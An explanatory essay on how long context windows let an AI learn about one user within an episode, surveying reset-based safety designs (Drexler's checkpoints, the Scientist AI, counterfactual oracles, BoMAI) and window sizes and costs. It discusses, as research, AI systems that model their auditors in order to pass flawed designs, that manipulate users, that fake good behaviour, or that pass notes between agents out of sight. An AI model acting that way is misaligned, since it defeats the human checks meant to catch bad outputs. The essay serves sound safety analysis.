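# Long context windows and what an AI learns about one user within a single episode

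## What is an episode, and why limit what an AI learns about people?

A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People use these models for help with code, designs, advice and explanations, often many times a day, and each request carries some information about the person who wrote it. Some proposals for building AI safely limit how much of this information accumulates by returning the system to a fixed starting state after each task, erasing what it learned about the user. For instance, Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, suggested restarting a problem-solving system from a saved checkpoint so that information from its tasks need not accumulate. How much protection this gives depends on how long the system runs between restarts.

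A mechanical engineer might make forty requests a day to a design assistant built on a language model, asking it to check a bolt pattern, pick an alloy for a pump housing or reword a note to a supplier. Software first splits her text into tokens, the units a language model reads and writes. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens are about 75 English words. If her requests average 75 words and the replies 300, each exchange takes about 500 tokens, and a working day about 20,000.

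The context window is the most tokens a model can take into account at once. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, describes it as a "working memory", separate from the text the model was trained on. Everything in a request counts toward it, including standing instructions, the user's messages, documents, images and tool results, and so does the reply the model is writing.

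This working memory lasts only as long as someone keeps refilling it. As Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains, the interface through which other programs call Claude is stateless by default, so the calling program has to send the full conversation again with each new message. When the engineer asks her fortieth question of the day, the design assistant sends the previous thirty-nine exchanges along with it, some 19,600 tokens in all. Those exchanges are the only trace of her day that the model has. The calling program can even insert replies that the model never wrote. (An option in beta testing lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation between requests, but it expires five minutes after the last one.)

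### What a reset clears

A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, can also hold knowledge relevant to the engineer. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use does not change them. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for general users, calls what a model can recall from its weights alone "parametric memory".

The design assistant's weights encode general facts, such as that aluminium corrodes faster in contact with steel and that engineers distrust a figure without units. It learns from its context that this engineer works in millimetres, that her usual supplier cannot hold tight tolerances, and that she rejects any design with a welded joint. If she mentions the welds at nine in the morning, the assistant can avoid them in the designs it gives her at four in the afternoon. Researchers call this in-context learning, which is a change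 in a model's behaviour caused by what is in its context, with the weights unchanged.

A hard reset returns the model to a fixed starting state that carries nothing over from earlier inputs. With a stateless model, the calling program only has to send the next request without the history. The model then loses what it learned about the supplier and the welds. The reset doesn't change the weights, so the model keeps what it learned in training about engineers in general. But if the assistant's maker retrains the model on the engineer's transcripts, the weights change and her habits become part of the starting state, which every later reset restores.

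An episode is the span of use, from one reset to the next, during which earlier inputs can still affect the model's outputs. It may not match the conversation the engineer sees on her screen. Some assistants save notes about a user and insert them at the start of later conversations. Some replace an overly long conversation with a summary, which developers call compaction. Under this definition, a new chat that opens with last week's notes belongs to the same episode as last week's chat.

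### Human models and user models

A human model is what a system has learned about people in general, such as how they judge, where they err and what persuades them. A user model is what a system has inferred about one particular user, whether or not it is written down anywhere. In a language model with fixed weights, the human model sits in the weights and the user model depends on the context, so a reset can remove only the user model. (Famous users are an exception, since the training text may already describe them.)

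Assistants aren't programmed with a user model, so whether a given language model forms one is an empirical question, and the early evidence was weaker than it looked. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recover a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model. The probes were right 94 to 98% of the time. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) then tested a classifier on the same task using only counts of words and short letter sequences in the conversations, with no language model. It scored 98% on age, the same as the probe, and came within two percentage points of the probes on the other three attributes. The wording of the role-played users' messages revealed these attributes, so a probe could score well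 whether or not the model had drawn any conclusion about the users. Whether the model forms a user model therefore remains an open question.

A more telling test is to change the supposed user model and see whether the answers change. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with three frozen open models of seven to eight billion weights. Each model first answered multiple-choice questions about the users in a large set of conversations. The researchers then trained a small add-on to compress the model's internal state at the end of a conversation into 128 numbers. They trained it so that a second copy of the model, which never saw the conversation, could use those numbers to give the same answers about the user.

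Editing the 128 numbers changed what the model inferred. In Llama-3.1-8B, editing them toward a different attribute, say from male to female, flipped 78% of the answers about that attribute, while a random edit of the same size flipped 13%. The targeted edits also flipped 37% of the answers about other attributes. Holmov and colleagues also changed whether a model refused a harmful request, without changing the request's wording, by editing the intent the model had inferred. These edits change the model's guess about the user, which may be wrong.

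### The case for an AI that knows little about people

An assistant that understands people is usually a better assistant, and much research on AI safety has relied on that understanding. In this research, a system learns what people want from their statements, choices and approval, because nobody can write it all down. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, argued for more caution. Ramana Kumar worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Scott Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the theory of safe AI. Their two main concerns about future systems with general abilities were audits and bugs.

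Kumar and Garrabrant's example for audits is a system that designs the mass transit network of a new city. Its developers are fairly confident, but not certain, that it is safe. They run it in a sandbox on invented city data, then on stranger data to see whether it holds up. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and arguments in their favour. Kumar and Garrabrant hold that whether the developers should go ahead with the real city depends heavily on whether the system models people. On reflection, people want a good transit network, but with limited time and information they can only check whether a design looks good to them. A system that has learned what looks good to its judges can pass that check with a design that isn't good.

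Suppose, for illustration, that half the designs a system proposes are good, and that the planners approve every good one. If the system doesn't know what impresses planners, they might also approve one in ten of its bad designs. The probability that an approved design is good is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. If the system does know what impresses planners, and they approve nine in ten of its bad designs, the probability falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.45), or about 53%. It was 50% before the audit, so the planners have learned almost nothing from it.

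Kumar and Garrabrant explain this using mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another and is zero when the two are independent. Human modelling raises the mutual information between a system's outputs and the human judgement used to audit them, which makes the audit less independent. They compare this to a student who prepares from past papers: as the score rises, it becomes a weaker measure of the student's grasp of the subject. Leaving out human models does not remove the problem entirely. If planners reject a flawed design and engineers then adjust the system until its designs pass, the repeated adjustment also favours designs that fool planners. But that pressure acts once per round of debugging, whereas a system that models its judges can apply it throughout its search for a design.

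The concern about bugs is that a team may have a sound theory of safe AI and still implement it wrongly. Designs close to the intended one therefore need to be safe too, and a mistake does more damage in a system whose behaviour depends on what people value. In Kumar and Garrabrant's toy example, a flipped sign makes a system pursue the reverse of its goal, which is less dangerous if the goal is abstract, such as solving puzzles, than if it is to satisfy human preferences. A small version of this happened at OpenAI in 2019, when a code change flipped the sign of the reward while researchers were training a text model on human ratings. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to write only such text, in fluent English.

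Manipulation is the bug that matters most for a system that talks to users. A system that can predict what people overlook and how they respond can more easily hide its activity, get around security or talk someone out of an objection. Kumar and Garrabrant write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." A small error could therefore turn a system that models people into one that manipulates them.

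For today's assistants, much of the choice Kumar and Garrabrant wanted developers to make has already been made. They noted that training on human text and video makes human models far more likely than training in an artificial environment does, and language models learn from human text. Developers can still control the user model, and the argument about audits applies especially to it, because the engineer who asks for the pump housing also checks it. After a month of her corrections, the context may show that she always examines wall thickness and seldom asks about fatigue life. An assistant that adapts to what she accepts could then get thick-walled housings with poor fatigue life past her, without any intent to deceive. Those corrections also contain good reasons for what she wants, which is why anyone would keep them.

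### What it costs to avoid human models

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that doing without human models is hard. It is unclear how to put a system without them to good use, because even a superb theorem prover does not by itself bring about a future that people would want. When people spell out their objectives in full, they tend to omit things they care about, and no one knows how to turn a vague request into a correct specification without some model of the person making it. Imitating human thought may also be the best way to perform well on many tasks.

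A remaining difficulty, which bears directly on resets, is that tasks reveal information about the people behind them. A transit network is for people to ride, so its specification contains information about them, and even abstract puzzles contain information about their designers. The engineer's questions about alloys and bolts reveal something about her employer, training and deadlines. Choosing a technical subject reduces this information but doesn't eliminate it.

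A further difficulty is that human oversight itself teaches a system about humans. Garrabrant raised this point in a conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, published as an edited transcript in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). Shah agreed and spelled it out. If overseers grade only results, such as whether a bridge design stands up in simulation, their feedback can be fairly independent of human psychology. If they also grade how the system reached its results, the feedback contains a good deal of information about how people think, and a system trained to satisfy it will tend to learn about its overseers. In his summary of the conversation, Shah treats this as the main argument against avoiding human models. He argues that a rule against them would also rule out human oversight of how a system thinks, which he expects to do more for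 safety than the rule would.

Garrabrant worries about oversight because it gives an AI system information about people. He thinks researchers might, with decades of effort, learn to tell whether a system is reasoning about physics or about humans, but he sees no hope of their telling whether it is modeling its overseers to help them or to manipulate them. Shah is much more optimistic about oversight, which explains most of their disagreement. They are closer on what AI should work on. Shah would steer it toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, which require knowledge of people.

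Resets seem to offer some of both. The engineer can correct her assistant as closely as she likes during an episode, and what her corrections revealed about her disappears at the end, provided nobody retrains the model on them. That works well if an episode is one task or one afternoon. But at 20,000 tokens a day, a window of a million tokens holds fifty working days of her exchanges, and some windows are larger. If one episode can hold months of one person's requests, what does a reset still limit?

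## Which AI designs rely on resets, and what do they assume?

Designers break an AI's work into episodes for two reasons. One is to make the system forget what it learned on one task before it starts the next. The other is to stop it from pursuing anything beyond the current task, and a system restricted this way may still remember everything. Only forgetting limits what a design assistant learns about the engineer who uses it.

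### Drexler's checkpoints

In his 2015 report, Drexler assumed that AI systems could already build better AI systems, that nobody could read what went on inside them, that people would use them anyway, and that no one yet had a full solution to the dangers. Developers who cannot inspect what a system has learned can still control what information goes into it.

Developers would start by having a capable AI produce the smallest program that can learn whatever it is taught. The MDL in Drexler's title stands for "minimum description length". Facts take up room and are easy to teach later, so the smallest learner would contain very few of them. Drexler's example is vocabulary, which a system can learn only through exposure to the language. Developers would then train copies of this nearly empty learner in one specialty each, using material they had checked. Drexler called this control of inputs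 "knowledge metering". A specialist in hypersonic aircraft might know about structures, heat and aerodynamics, but nothing about politics or human language.

This scheme has a gap because, as Drexler noted, the tasks in some fields carry significant information about seemingly unrelated parts of the world. He proposed saving a checkpoint of the trained specialist and starting every task from it. Each task may still reveal something, but the specialist can't combine information from different tasks. Drexler thought engineers would find this natural, since a system that always starts in the same state behaves consistently and is easier to debug.

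A specialist AI without human language can't talk to an engineer, so Drexler sketched a layered system for design work. The outer layer is a "chat-and-sketch bot" with information about her language, field and preference settings. It turns the discussion into annotated diagrams and tables of performance criteria. A specification generator converts these into a formal, essentially physical description of the task and passes it to an inner group of programs, which do all the engineering by proposing designs and testing them in simulation. Another translator sends back the results, along with any warning that the requirements are ambiguous or contradictory.

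Suppose the engineer tells the bot that she won't accept welds because one failed on her last job. The inner programs might receive only a ban on welded joints, without the reason for it. The bot learns both, and it is also the component that explains the finished design to her. Drexler allowed that any or all of the components could start each task from a fixed state. If the bot did so, she would have to mention the welds every time, or someone would have to store her settings elsewhere and load them at the start, which would restore part of the user model.

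A system that forgot everything would solve the same problems over and over, so Drexler permitted one kind of memory, a catalogue of past designs. A component he called the curator stores designs that are new and perform well, and the design programs can look them up later. He compared this to memoization, in which a program saves a computed result to avoid computing it again. He wanted the curator to store each design in a compact standard form, so that the design contains less information and is useful for more problems.

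How much such a catalogue reveals about users depends on who or what picks the entries. A housing chosen for its performance in a simulated pressure test carries little information about the person who asked for it. If the curator instead kept the designs that the engineer approved, the catalogue would fill with weldless housings and become a record of her taste that restarts would not erase.

Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), Drexler kept the restarts but no longer held that a safe system always has to know little. Good translation, for example, requires knowledge of human motives, cultural references and sports, and a program can have all of it and still only translate. He argued that computers make it easy to separate doing a task from learning across tasks, because their memory is a distinct component. He also argued that using copies without memory makes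 it harder for several AI systems to cooperate in deceiving people, because each copy makes a single decision without knowing what came before.

### The Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a more recent design that forgets by definition, a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events but pursues no goals. They argue that an agent typically carries an internal state that holds its goals and situation, and updates that state as new observations arrive. The Scientist AI would have no such state. Each question would go to a "fresh instance" whose answer depends only on that question, so the same question asked twice would get the same answer. Someone could turn the system into an agent just by feeding its answers and new observations back into the next question.

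Bengio and colleagues admit a weakness in this approach. An agent that had somehow formed inside the system could try to work out its situation from details in the question, such as who is asking, what the system said earlier, or what people will do with the answer. They suggest leaving any reference to the AI out of the question or, where that isn't possible, stipulating in the question that the AI is cut off from the world.

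Both remedies address what the system can work out about itself, but they do little about what it can learn about the user. The engineer could attach a year of correspondence to a question about a pump, and none of it need mention an AI. The 2025 design even lets the system use a recurrent mechanism to work through a long input, provided that the mechanism starts afresh with each query.

The later version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), defines the predictor as a function Q that takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. The predictor is stateless, meaning that it keeps no writable memory between queries. Bengio and colleagues call this a "further mitigation" against strategies that need such memory, and it serves that purpose even if x contains a great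 deal about somebody. Their main safety argument concerns training, which never rewards the predictor for the effects its answers have on the world.

### Episodes that limit only reward

An older line of work uses episodes to limit what a system has reason to pursue. It studies oracles, which are AIs that can only answer questions. A clever oracle might choose answers that manipulate its readers into giving it more power. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) described two designs that remove this motive.

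The counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Someone asks it for a company's profit next quarter, say, and it produces a number. With some small probability, the software hides that number from everyone, waits for the real profit and scores the oracle on how close it came. Otherwise the oracle gets nothing, its episode ends, and only then do people see the answer. The reward is

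R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the software hides the answer and 0 if it doesn't, F is the true profit, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a score such as −(F − o)², which is highest on average when o is the expected value of F. A manipulative answer gains the oracle nothing, because it can work only on readers, and the reward is zero whenever there are readers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. They made published predictions partly self-fulfilling, so that a company due to earn 6 would earn 7.8 if a prediction of 6 was published. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones, because it had learned to predict what companies would earn if its predictions stayed hidden.

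The low-bandwidth oracle may choose only from a short list of answers that its makers consider safe. Its reward for each answer must depend on that answer alone, because if later answers counted too, it might give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together.

Neither design restricts what the oracle knows. Armstrong and O'Rourke want a knowledgeable oracle for subtle questions, such as which of several research projects to fund. The funders would back the oracle's choice and a second project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out, possibly judging this subjectively. Armstrong and O'Rourke write that the oracle can do this well if it is "sufficiently smart and knowledgeable about us and our future reactions."

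*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes the plainest example of this separation, a theoretical design called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text, types replies and gives it rewards. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn zero reward. BoMAI's rewards for that episode are therefore fixed before its words can affect the outside world, so taking over the world would earn it no extra reward.

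At step j of episode i, BoMAI picks actions that maximise

V = E[ r(i, j) + r(i, j+1) + … + r(i, m−1) | h ]

where E is the expected value, r(i, j) is the reward at that step, m is the number of steps in an episode, and h is the history. The sum stops at the end of the current episode. The history h, however, goes back to the first step of the first episode. At the start of each episode BoMAI picks the model of the world that is most probable given everything it has ever seen, and uses it to predict what the operator will type and how much reward will follow. A good model of the world is therefore in large part a good model of the operator.

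BoMAI also learns about a second person. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, and BoMAI is more likely to hand over control the more it expects to learn about the world and the mentor's habits. It keeps a probability for each possible description of how the mentor behaves and carries these probabilities into later episodes. What it has learned about either person would also be hard to delete. In the journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) note that the model of the world may contain nothing people would recognise as a description of the world, so they treat the model as a black box.

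Cohen and colleagues did not overlook any of this. They intended the design to remain safe "even if it became omniscient", but their proof is about power-seeking, and it holds only in the long run and for an algorithm that needs far too much computation to run. They also concede that BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing solutions, which will be correct only to the extent that the operator can recognise a correct solution. They regard this as a failure that people could fix by trial and error. Kumar and Garrabrant would consider it a serious fault, because they worried that a system that models its judges makes their checks worthless. BoMAI could be very good at getting the operator to accept bad designs even if it never sought power.

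A system that resets before each choice can also pursue long-term goals. A video recommender could start every choice from the same state and still pick the clip it predicts will keep people watching longest over the coming weeks. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that, under mild assumptions, choosing one item at a time by a long-term measure amounts to optimising for the long term. It adds that even a system that optimises only for the short term can influence people, sometimes in elaborate ways.

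These differences are easy to miss because "episode" has more than one meaning. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of whether models might fake good behaviour during training, distinguishes the "incentivized episode" from the "intuitive episode". The first is the period over which training pushes a model to care about results, and the second is any other unit that people call an episode. Neither has to match the period over which a model can use what a user told it. For example, training might reward an assistant for one reply at a time, while the engineer thinks of each chat as an episode and her saved notes last for months.

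### Three assumptions behind a reset

Mutual information, which Kumar and Garrabrant used to describe audits, can also show what a reset leaves alone. Let U stand for the facts about one user, W for the model's weights, M for anything carried over from earlier episodes, and X for everything in the current episode. The information about her that is available to the model when it answers is

I(U; W, M, X) = I(U; W) + I(U; M | W) + I(U; X | W, M)

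The vertical bar means "beyond what is already available from". A hard reset makes the middle term zero and leaves the others unchanged. Resets therefore keep the total low only if the weights hold little about this user, nothing crosses the reset, and one episode reveals little.

Drexler's 2015 scheme limited what the system knew in three ways. Distillation and metering limited what it knew at the start, restarts stopped it from accumulating more, and the layered interface reduced what each task revealed. A design assistant that runs on an ordinary language model and resets between tasks has only the restarts.

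**The weights hold little about this user.** This assumption is probably true of a model fresh from training, except when the user is famous or a prolific author. The exception would also apply to the Scientist AI, because its training data consists mostly of records of what named sources stated, and when and where they stated it.

Later training can weaken the assumption. Drexler expected developers to pool experience from large deployments, including users' criticism and advice. Bengio and colleagues rule out feeding the consequences of the predictor's answers back into the same training run, but would allow them in a larger dataset for a later run. Pooling dilutes each person's contribution, but resets don't remove what remains of it.

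Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from human text, raises a broader objection. Drexler's learner was to start with no vocabulary and no idea of what impresses a reviewer. A pretrained model starts with a model of people, and resets don't remove it. Drexler's later work accepts this and sees a benefit in it. He cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that almost everything ever written is about people doing things and other people having opinions about it, and suggests that AI could use such text to predict what people will approve of. The Scientist AI would also learn to explain human behaviour.

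A reset clears only the user model, so it offers much less protection than having no human model would. A freshly reset assistant may still know that reviewers like tidy drawings and tire towards the end of a long document.

The human model also makes each request more revealing in practice. Mutual information measures what an ideal reader could extract, and real systems extract less. One of Drexler's inner specialists would treat a ban on welds as a constraint on shape, but a language model trained on many engineers' complaints about welds may infer that the user has had one fail.

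Designs that rely on resets assume that nothing carries over from one episode to the next. This is the easiest of their assumptions to build into a system, but many products break it on purpose. According to *PromptPET* (2026), a paper on disguising private details in prompts, OpenAI's ChatGPT keeps facts about its users and references to their past conversations, and builds an evolving profile of each user. Some services now let people take such a profile to another application. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that a system can later treat a passing remark as established knowledge, and recommends explicit controls over what a system may write to memory, keep, retrieve and delete.

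Information can also pass between contexts without anyone planning it. In security tests that Lu and Bengio (2026) describe in *AI Safety*, agents that were supposed to work independently left notes for one another in a shared software service. Clearing each agent's context would not have deleted the notes.

**Resets assume that one episode reveals little.** Drexler warned in a 2015 report that, with informal knowledge about the world, it may be extraordinarily hard to judge how much a system can infer from what it has been given. In 2019 he described a familiar worst case, in which a superintelligent system infers extensive knowledge from minimal information. Resets would achieve very little against such a system, because it would already have learned most of what it could use from a single task. They are most useful when one task reveals little but a few hundred together reveal a lot.

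Resets are useful there only if an episode is one task or a handful, and these designs set no numerical limit on an episode's size. Drexler's design restarts the AI after each task, however large the task is. Bengio and colleagues require queries "of bounded token length" without naming the bound. A limit of a thousand tokens or of ten million would satisfy their definition, and ten million tokens could hold five hundred of the engineer's working days.

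## How much of one person's history fits in a context window?

Only the largest available windows could hold five hundred of the engineer's working days. Most leading models are limited to about a million tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists that size for the model Anthropic released in November 2026. 杨 (2026) reports in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a window of 1,048,576 tokens.

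OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol can also take a million tokens, but its default is lower. In October 2026, OpenAI raised the default in Codex and Work from 272,000 tokens to 500,000 (IT之家, *OpenAI宣布GPT-6.1 Sol默认上下文长度从272k提升至500k*, 2026). Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said 500,000 tokens best balances experience and performance for the great majority of users, who can still change the default.

Two smaller companies report longer windows. On 2 December, Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) announced a window of four million tokens. At that length, Savant scored 92.6% on RULER, a set of 13 tasks that require a model to find or combine items scattered through a long text. Mirendil (2026), a company that builds tools for AI research, gives its coding model Fern a window of up to ten million tokens. The day after Mirendil's announcement in November, EconoTimes'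 *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026) still listed access to Fern as "coming soon".

Mirendil describes ten million tokens as enough for "days of an agent's work". An agent, a model that carries out a long task by itself, fills its window with the files it opens and the output of the programs it runs. The engineer mostly types, so the same window would last her about two years. Developers have good reasons to want long windows that are unrelated to learning about users, but a window built for an agent can hold a person's history just as well.

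### Window sizes since 2024

In the spring of 2023, leading models could take between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, less than two days of the engineer's history. Google's Gemini 1.5 raised the limit to a million in February 2024. Software developer Simon Willison noted at the time, in *20 posts tagged “long-context”*, that Google offered a million tokens in a limited preview and reported promising research results with ten million. According to the research group Epoch AI, Google never released the ten-million version because it cost too much to run. By May 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro had a window of two million tokens.

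Epoch AI measured the growth of context windows using data on 123 models released up to June 2025. For models whose windows were among the ten longest at release, it found that length had grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 10-fold to 50-fold.

Growth since then has been far slower. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Scout with a claimed window of ten million tokens. If the record had kept growing 30-fold a year from there, it would have reached nearly three billion by December 2026, and even 10-fold growth would have taken it to about 460 million. New models at the top end still offer ten million, including Protea, which its maker Refiant calls one of the largest ever made publicly available, according to SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026). In August 2024, before any of these releases,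 the startup Magic announced that it had trained a model with a window of 100 million tokens, in a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced.

The leading models levelled off at one million tokens. According to FutureSearch's *What maximum INPUT context window will Gemini 3.5 Pro officially advertise* (2026), Google advertised two million tokens as "coming soon" for Gemini 2.5 Pro but kept it at one million. Gemini 4 Argon has half the window that Gemini 1.5 Pro had in May 2024. OpenAI reached one million with GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and Anthropic offered it for Claude Sonnet 4 that August. AI Central's *The million token models* concluded in 2026 that window size no longer set models apart.

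Models kept getting better at using the space. Epoch AI found in 2025 that, on two benchmarks, the input length at which the best models still answered 80% of questions correctly had risen more than 250-fold in nine months, though a few models account for much of that rise. A leading model can hold about as much of the engineer's history as it could two years ago, but it can use a larger share of it.

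### From tokens to working days

How long a window lasts depends on how much she writes and on what the design assistant keeps. The figure of 20,000 tokens a day is based on short messages, with 100 tokens from her and 400 in reply. If she often pastes in part of a specification, her requests might average 300 tokens and the replies 1,000. Forty such exchanges a day would use 52,000 tokens and fill a million-token window in 19 working days.

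The calling program could fit many more days into the window by dropping the replies and keeping only her requests. At 300 tokens each, her requests come to 12,000 tokens a day, so a million tokens would hold 83 days of them. Some would be hard to follow without the replies ("no, thicker than that"), but her requests contain most of what reveals her habits.

| Window | Long requests only (12,000 a day) | Short exchanges (20,000 a day) | Long exchanges (52,000 a day) |
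|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 tokens (GPT-6.1 Sol's default) | 42 working days | 25 | 10 |
| 1 million (most leading models) | 83 | 50 | 19 |
| 4 million (Savant) | 333 | 200 | 77 |
| 10 million (Fern) | 833 | 500 | 192 |

In the fastest of these cases, Fern's window would hold about nine months of her work, and in the slowest more than three years. These numbers are rough, partly because converting words to tokens is imprecise. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts 100 tokens at 60 to 80 English words, so a million tokens could be 600,000 to 800,000 words. The window also has to leave room for the model's reply. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a maximum reply of 128,000 tokens for that model, the one before Fable 5.2. Setting that much aside would cut fifty days of short exchanges to about 44.

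Documents fill the window faster than conversation does. Epoch AI assumes 250 to 500 words on a page and four tokens for every three words, so a 300-page engineering standard takes between 100,000 and 200,000 tokens, the same as five to ten days of the engineer's short exchanges. An AI also learns much less about her from the standard, since thousands of other engineers use it. Two full windows can therefore contain very different amounts of information about their users.

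Requests to an assistant are only a small part of what a person does in a day. In a discussion of whether very long contexts could let models learn on the job, Epoch AI made a rough estimate of how much a person reads and thinks. It assumed that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day, about three research papers, and thinks for six hours at the pace of speech. At 125 words a minute, that is 45,000 words of thought, or 60,000 tokens. Epoch rounds the total up to 100,000 tokens a day, or about 35 million a year. A million tokens would hold ten days of this, and Fern's window would hold about a hundred. The engineer's short exchanges come to a fifth of Epoch's estimate, though the estimate only gives a sense of scale, since nobody can record a person's thoughts.

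Video fills a window much sooner. Epoch assumes that an AI watching a computer screen takes in two frames a second at 250 tokens a frame, or 500 tokens a second. At that rate, a million tokens last just over half an hour, and ten million last under six hours. Epoch calculates that ten billion tokens would hold eight months of continuous recording. That would cover almost three years of eight-hour working days.

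An assistant that watches the engineer's screen could learn how she works from far fewer than two frames a second. One screenshot a minute, at the same 250 tokens each, would take 120,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so a million-token window would hold more than a week of her work. Screens full of small text may need more tokens per image, in which case the window would hold fewer days. A week of screenshots could show the drawings she abandoned and the emails she rewrote, which she would never have put in a request.

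### What a long window costs

A model relates the words in its context through attention, which compares each token with every token before it. Each time attention runs on n tokens, it makes roughly n²/2 comparisons. One of the engineer's days, at 20,000 tokens, takes 200 million comparisons. Fifty days, at a million tokens, take 500 billion, which is 2,500 times as many comparisons for 50 times as much text.

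Software can avoid repeating most of this work by storing the intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache. A new request then only requires comparing its own tokens with the stored ones. But the cache takes a lot of memory. In the statement that Willison reproduced, Magic calculated that storing the cache for 100 million tokens with Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, would take 638 of Nvidia's H100 chips per user. The cache grows in proportion to the text, so a million tokens would take more than six of those chips for as long as the engineer's history stayed loaded.

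Sparse attention reduces computation by comparing each token with only some of the earlier ones. Choosing which ones can itself take a lot of computation if the model has to score every pair first. Subquadratic built Savant around a method that chooses tokens by content, and the computation for both choosing and comparing grows in proportion to the length of the text. At four million tokens, each attention layer needs 575 times less computation to read the input than it would with ordinary attention. Savant begins its answer after about 10 seconds for a million tokens and 45 seconds for four million. Four times the text takes 4.4 times as long, whereas it would take sixteen times as long if the time grew purely quadratically.

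The price of a long history depends heavily on caching. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, or $0.20 when the model reads them from a cache. Google Cloud charges $4 uncached and $0.20 cached for Gemini 4 Argon from December 2026. The engineer's company pays for the whole history again each time the design assistant resends it.

Suppose a user fills a million-token window with 2,000 short exchanges over fifty working days, and the assistant never resets. Each request resends the history so far, which averages half a million tokens, for a total of about a billion. On Fable 5.2 that costs $8,000 without a cache and $200 with one. Caches expire when unused, so the first request each morning might be charged at full price, which would add about $200. If the assistant cleared its context every evening, resending would cost about $160 without a cache and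 $4 with one.

Resets therefore save money, but caching has made the saving small compared with an engineer's salary. Keeping her history in the context window costs $8 a day with caching instead of $160, so even a company that would never pay the higher price might not notice the expense.

Providers have also been removing the surcharges that discouraged long inputs. When Anthropic first offered a million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4, it doubled the input price of any request over 200,000 tokens, according to Willison. In March 2026 it dropped the surcharge for two newer models, so a request of 900,000 tokens now costs the same per token as one of 9,000, according to Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. OpenAI and Google still charged more for long requests at that time. IT之家 reports that OpenAI stopped applying its long-context charge to subscription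 use when it introduced the new default for GPT-6.1 Sol.

### How much of the window people use

A model's window is an upper limit, and the software around it often allows less. Google advertises a million tokens to subscribers of its Gemini app, but Simons (2026) reported in *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* that some of them complained their chats forgot things far sooner. In January 2025, Willison ran a model with a million-token window on his own computer and sent it about 63,000 tokens of code. The model described what seemed to be only the last file, because Ollama, the software he used to run it, had a default limit of 2,048 tokens and had cut off the rest.

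Most conversations are also short. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) collects a million conversations from a free website where people could try 25 models. The average conversation had two exchanges, with about 70 tokens in each prompt and 215 in each reply. At roughly 570 tokens per conversation, a million-token window could hold about 1,750 of them.

People trying out a chatbot in 2023 had little reason to stay long, but some work sessions now run far longer. Sottiaux's stated reason for raising GPT-6.1 Sol's default context limit was that the model would have to compact its context much less often, which implies that some sessions were reaching the old limit of 272,000 tokens. These sessions were in OpenAI's tools for coding and office work, where files and program output take up much of the space.

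If every conversation is its own episode, the typical one reveals only what a person can convey in a few hundred tokens, so the size of the context window hardly matters. Size becomes important when software joins conversations together. Three conversations a day of the 2023 average length add up to about 620,000 tokens in a year, and a service that kept them all could give them to a current model at once.

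## Can reading a history in context replace retraining on it?

Fine-tuning, the older way to adapt a model to a person, trains it further on new examples and saves the changed weights. A service can instead load a year of the person's conversations into the model's context, which leaves the weights unchanged. In recent comparisons, models that read a set of facts in context used them at least as well as models did after simple fine-tuning on the same text. A promise not to train on users' data may therefore not be enough to keep a model from learning much about someone, especially during a long episode.

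### How a model with fixed weights can learn

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that represent each token as a list of numbers and pass these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer starts with attention, which computes three more lists from each token's numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, gives more weight to tokens whose keys match well, and adds the weighted mix of their values to the newest token's numbers. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's numbers into a probability for every token that could come next.

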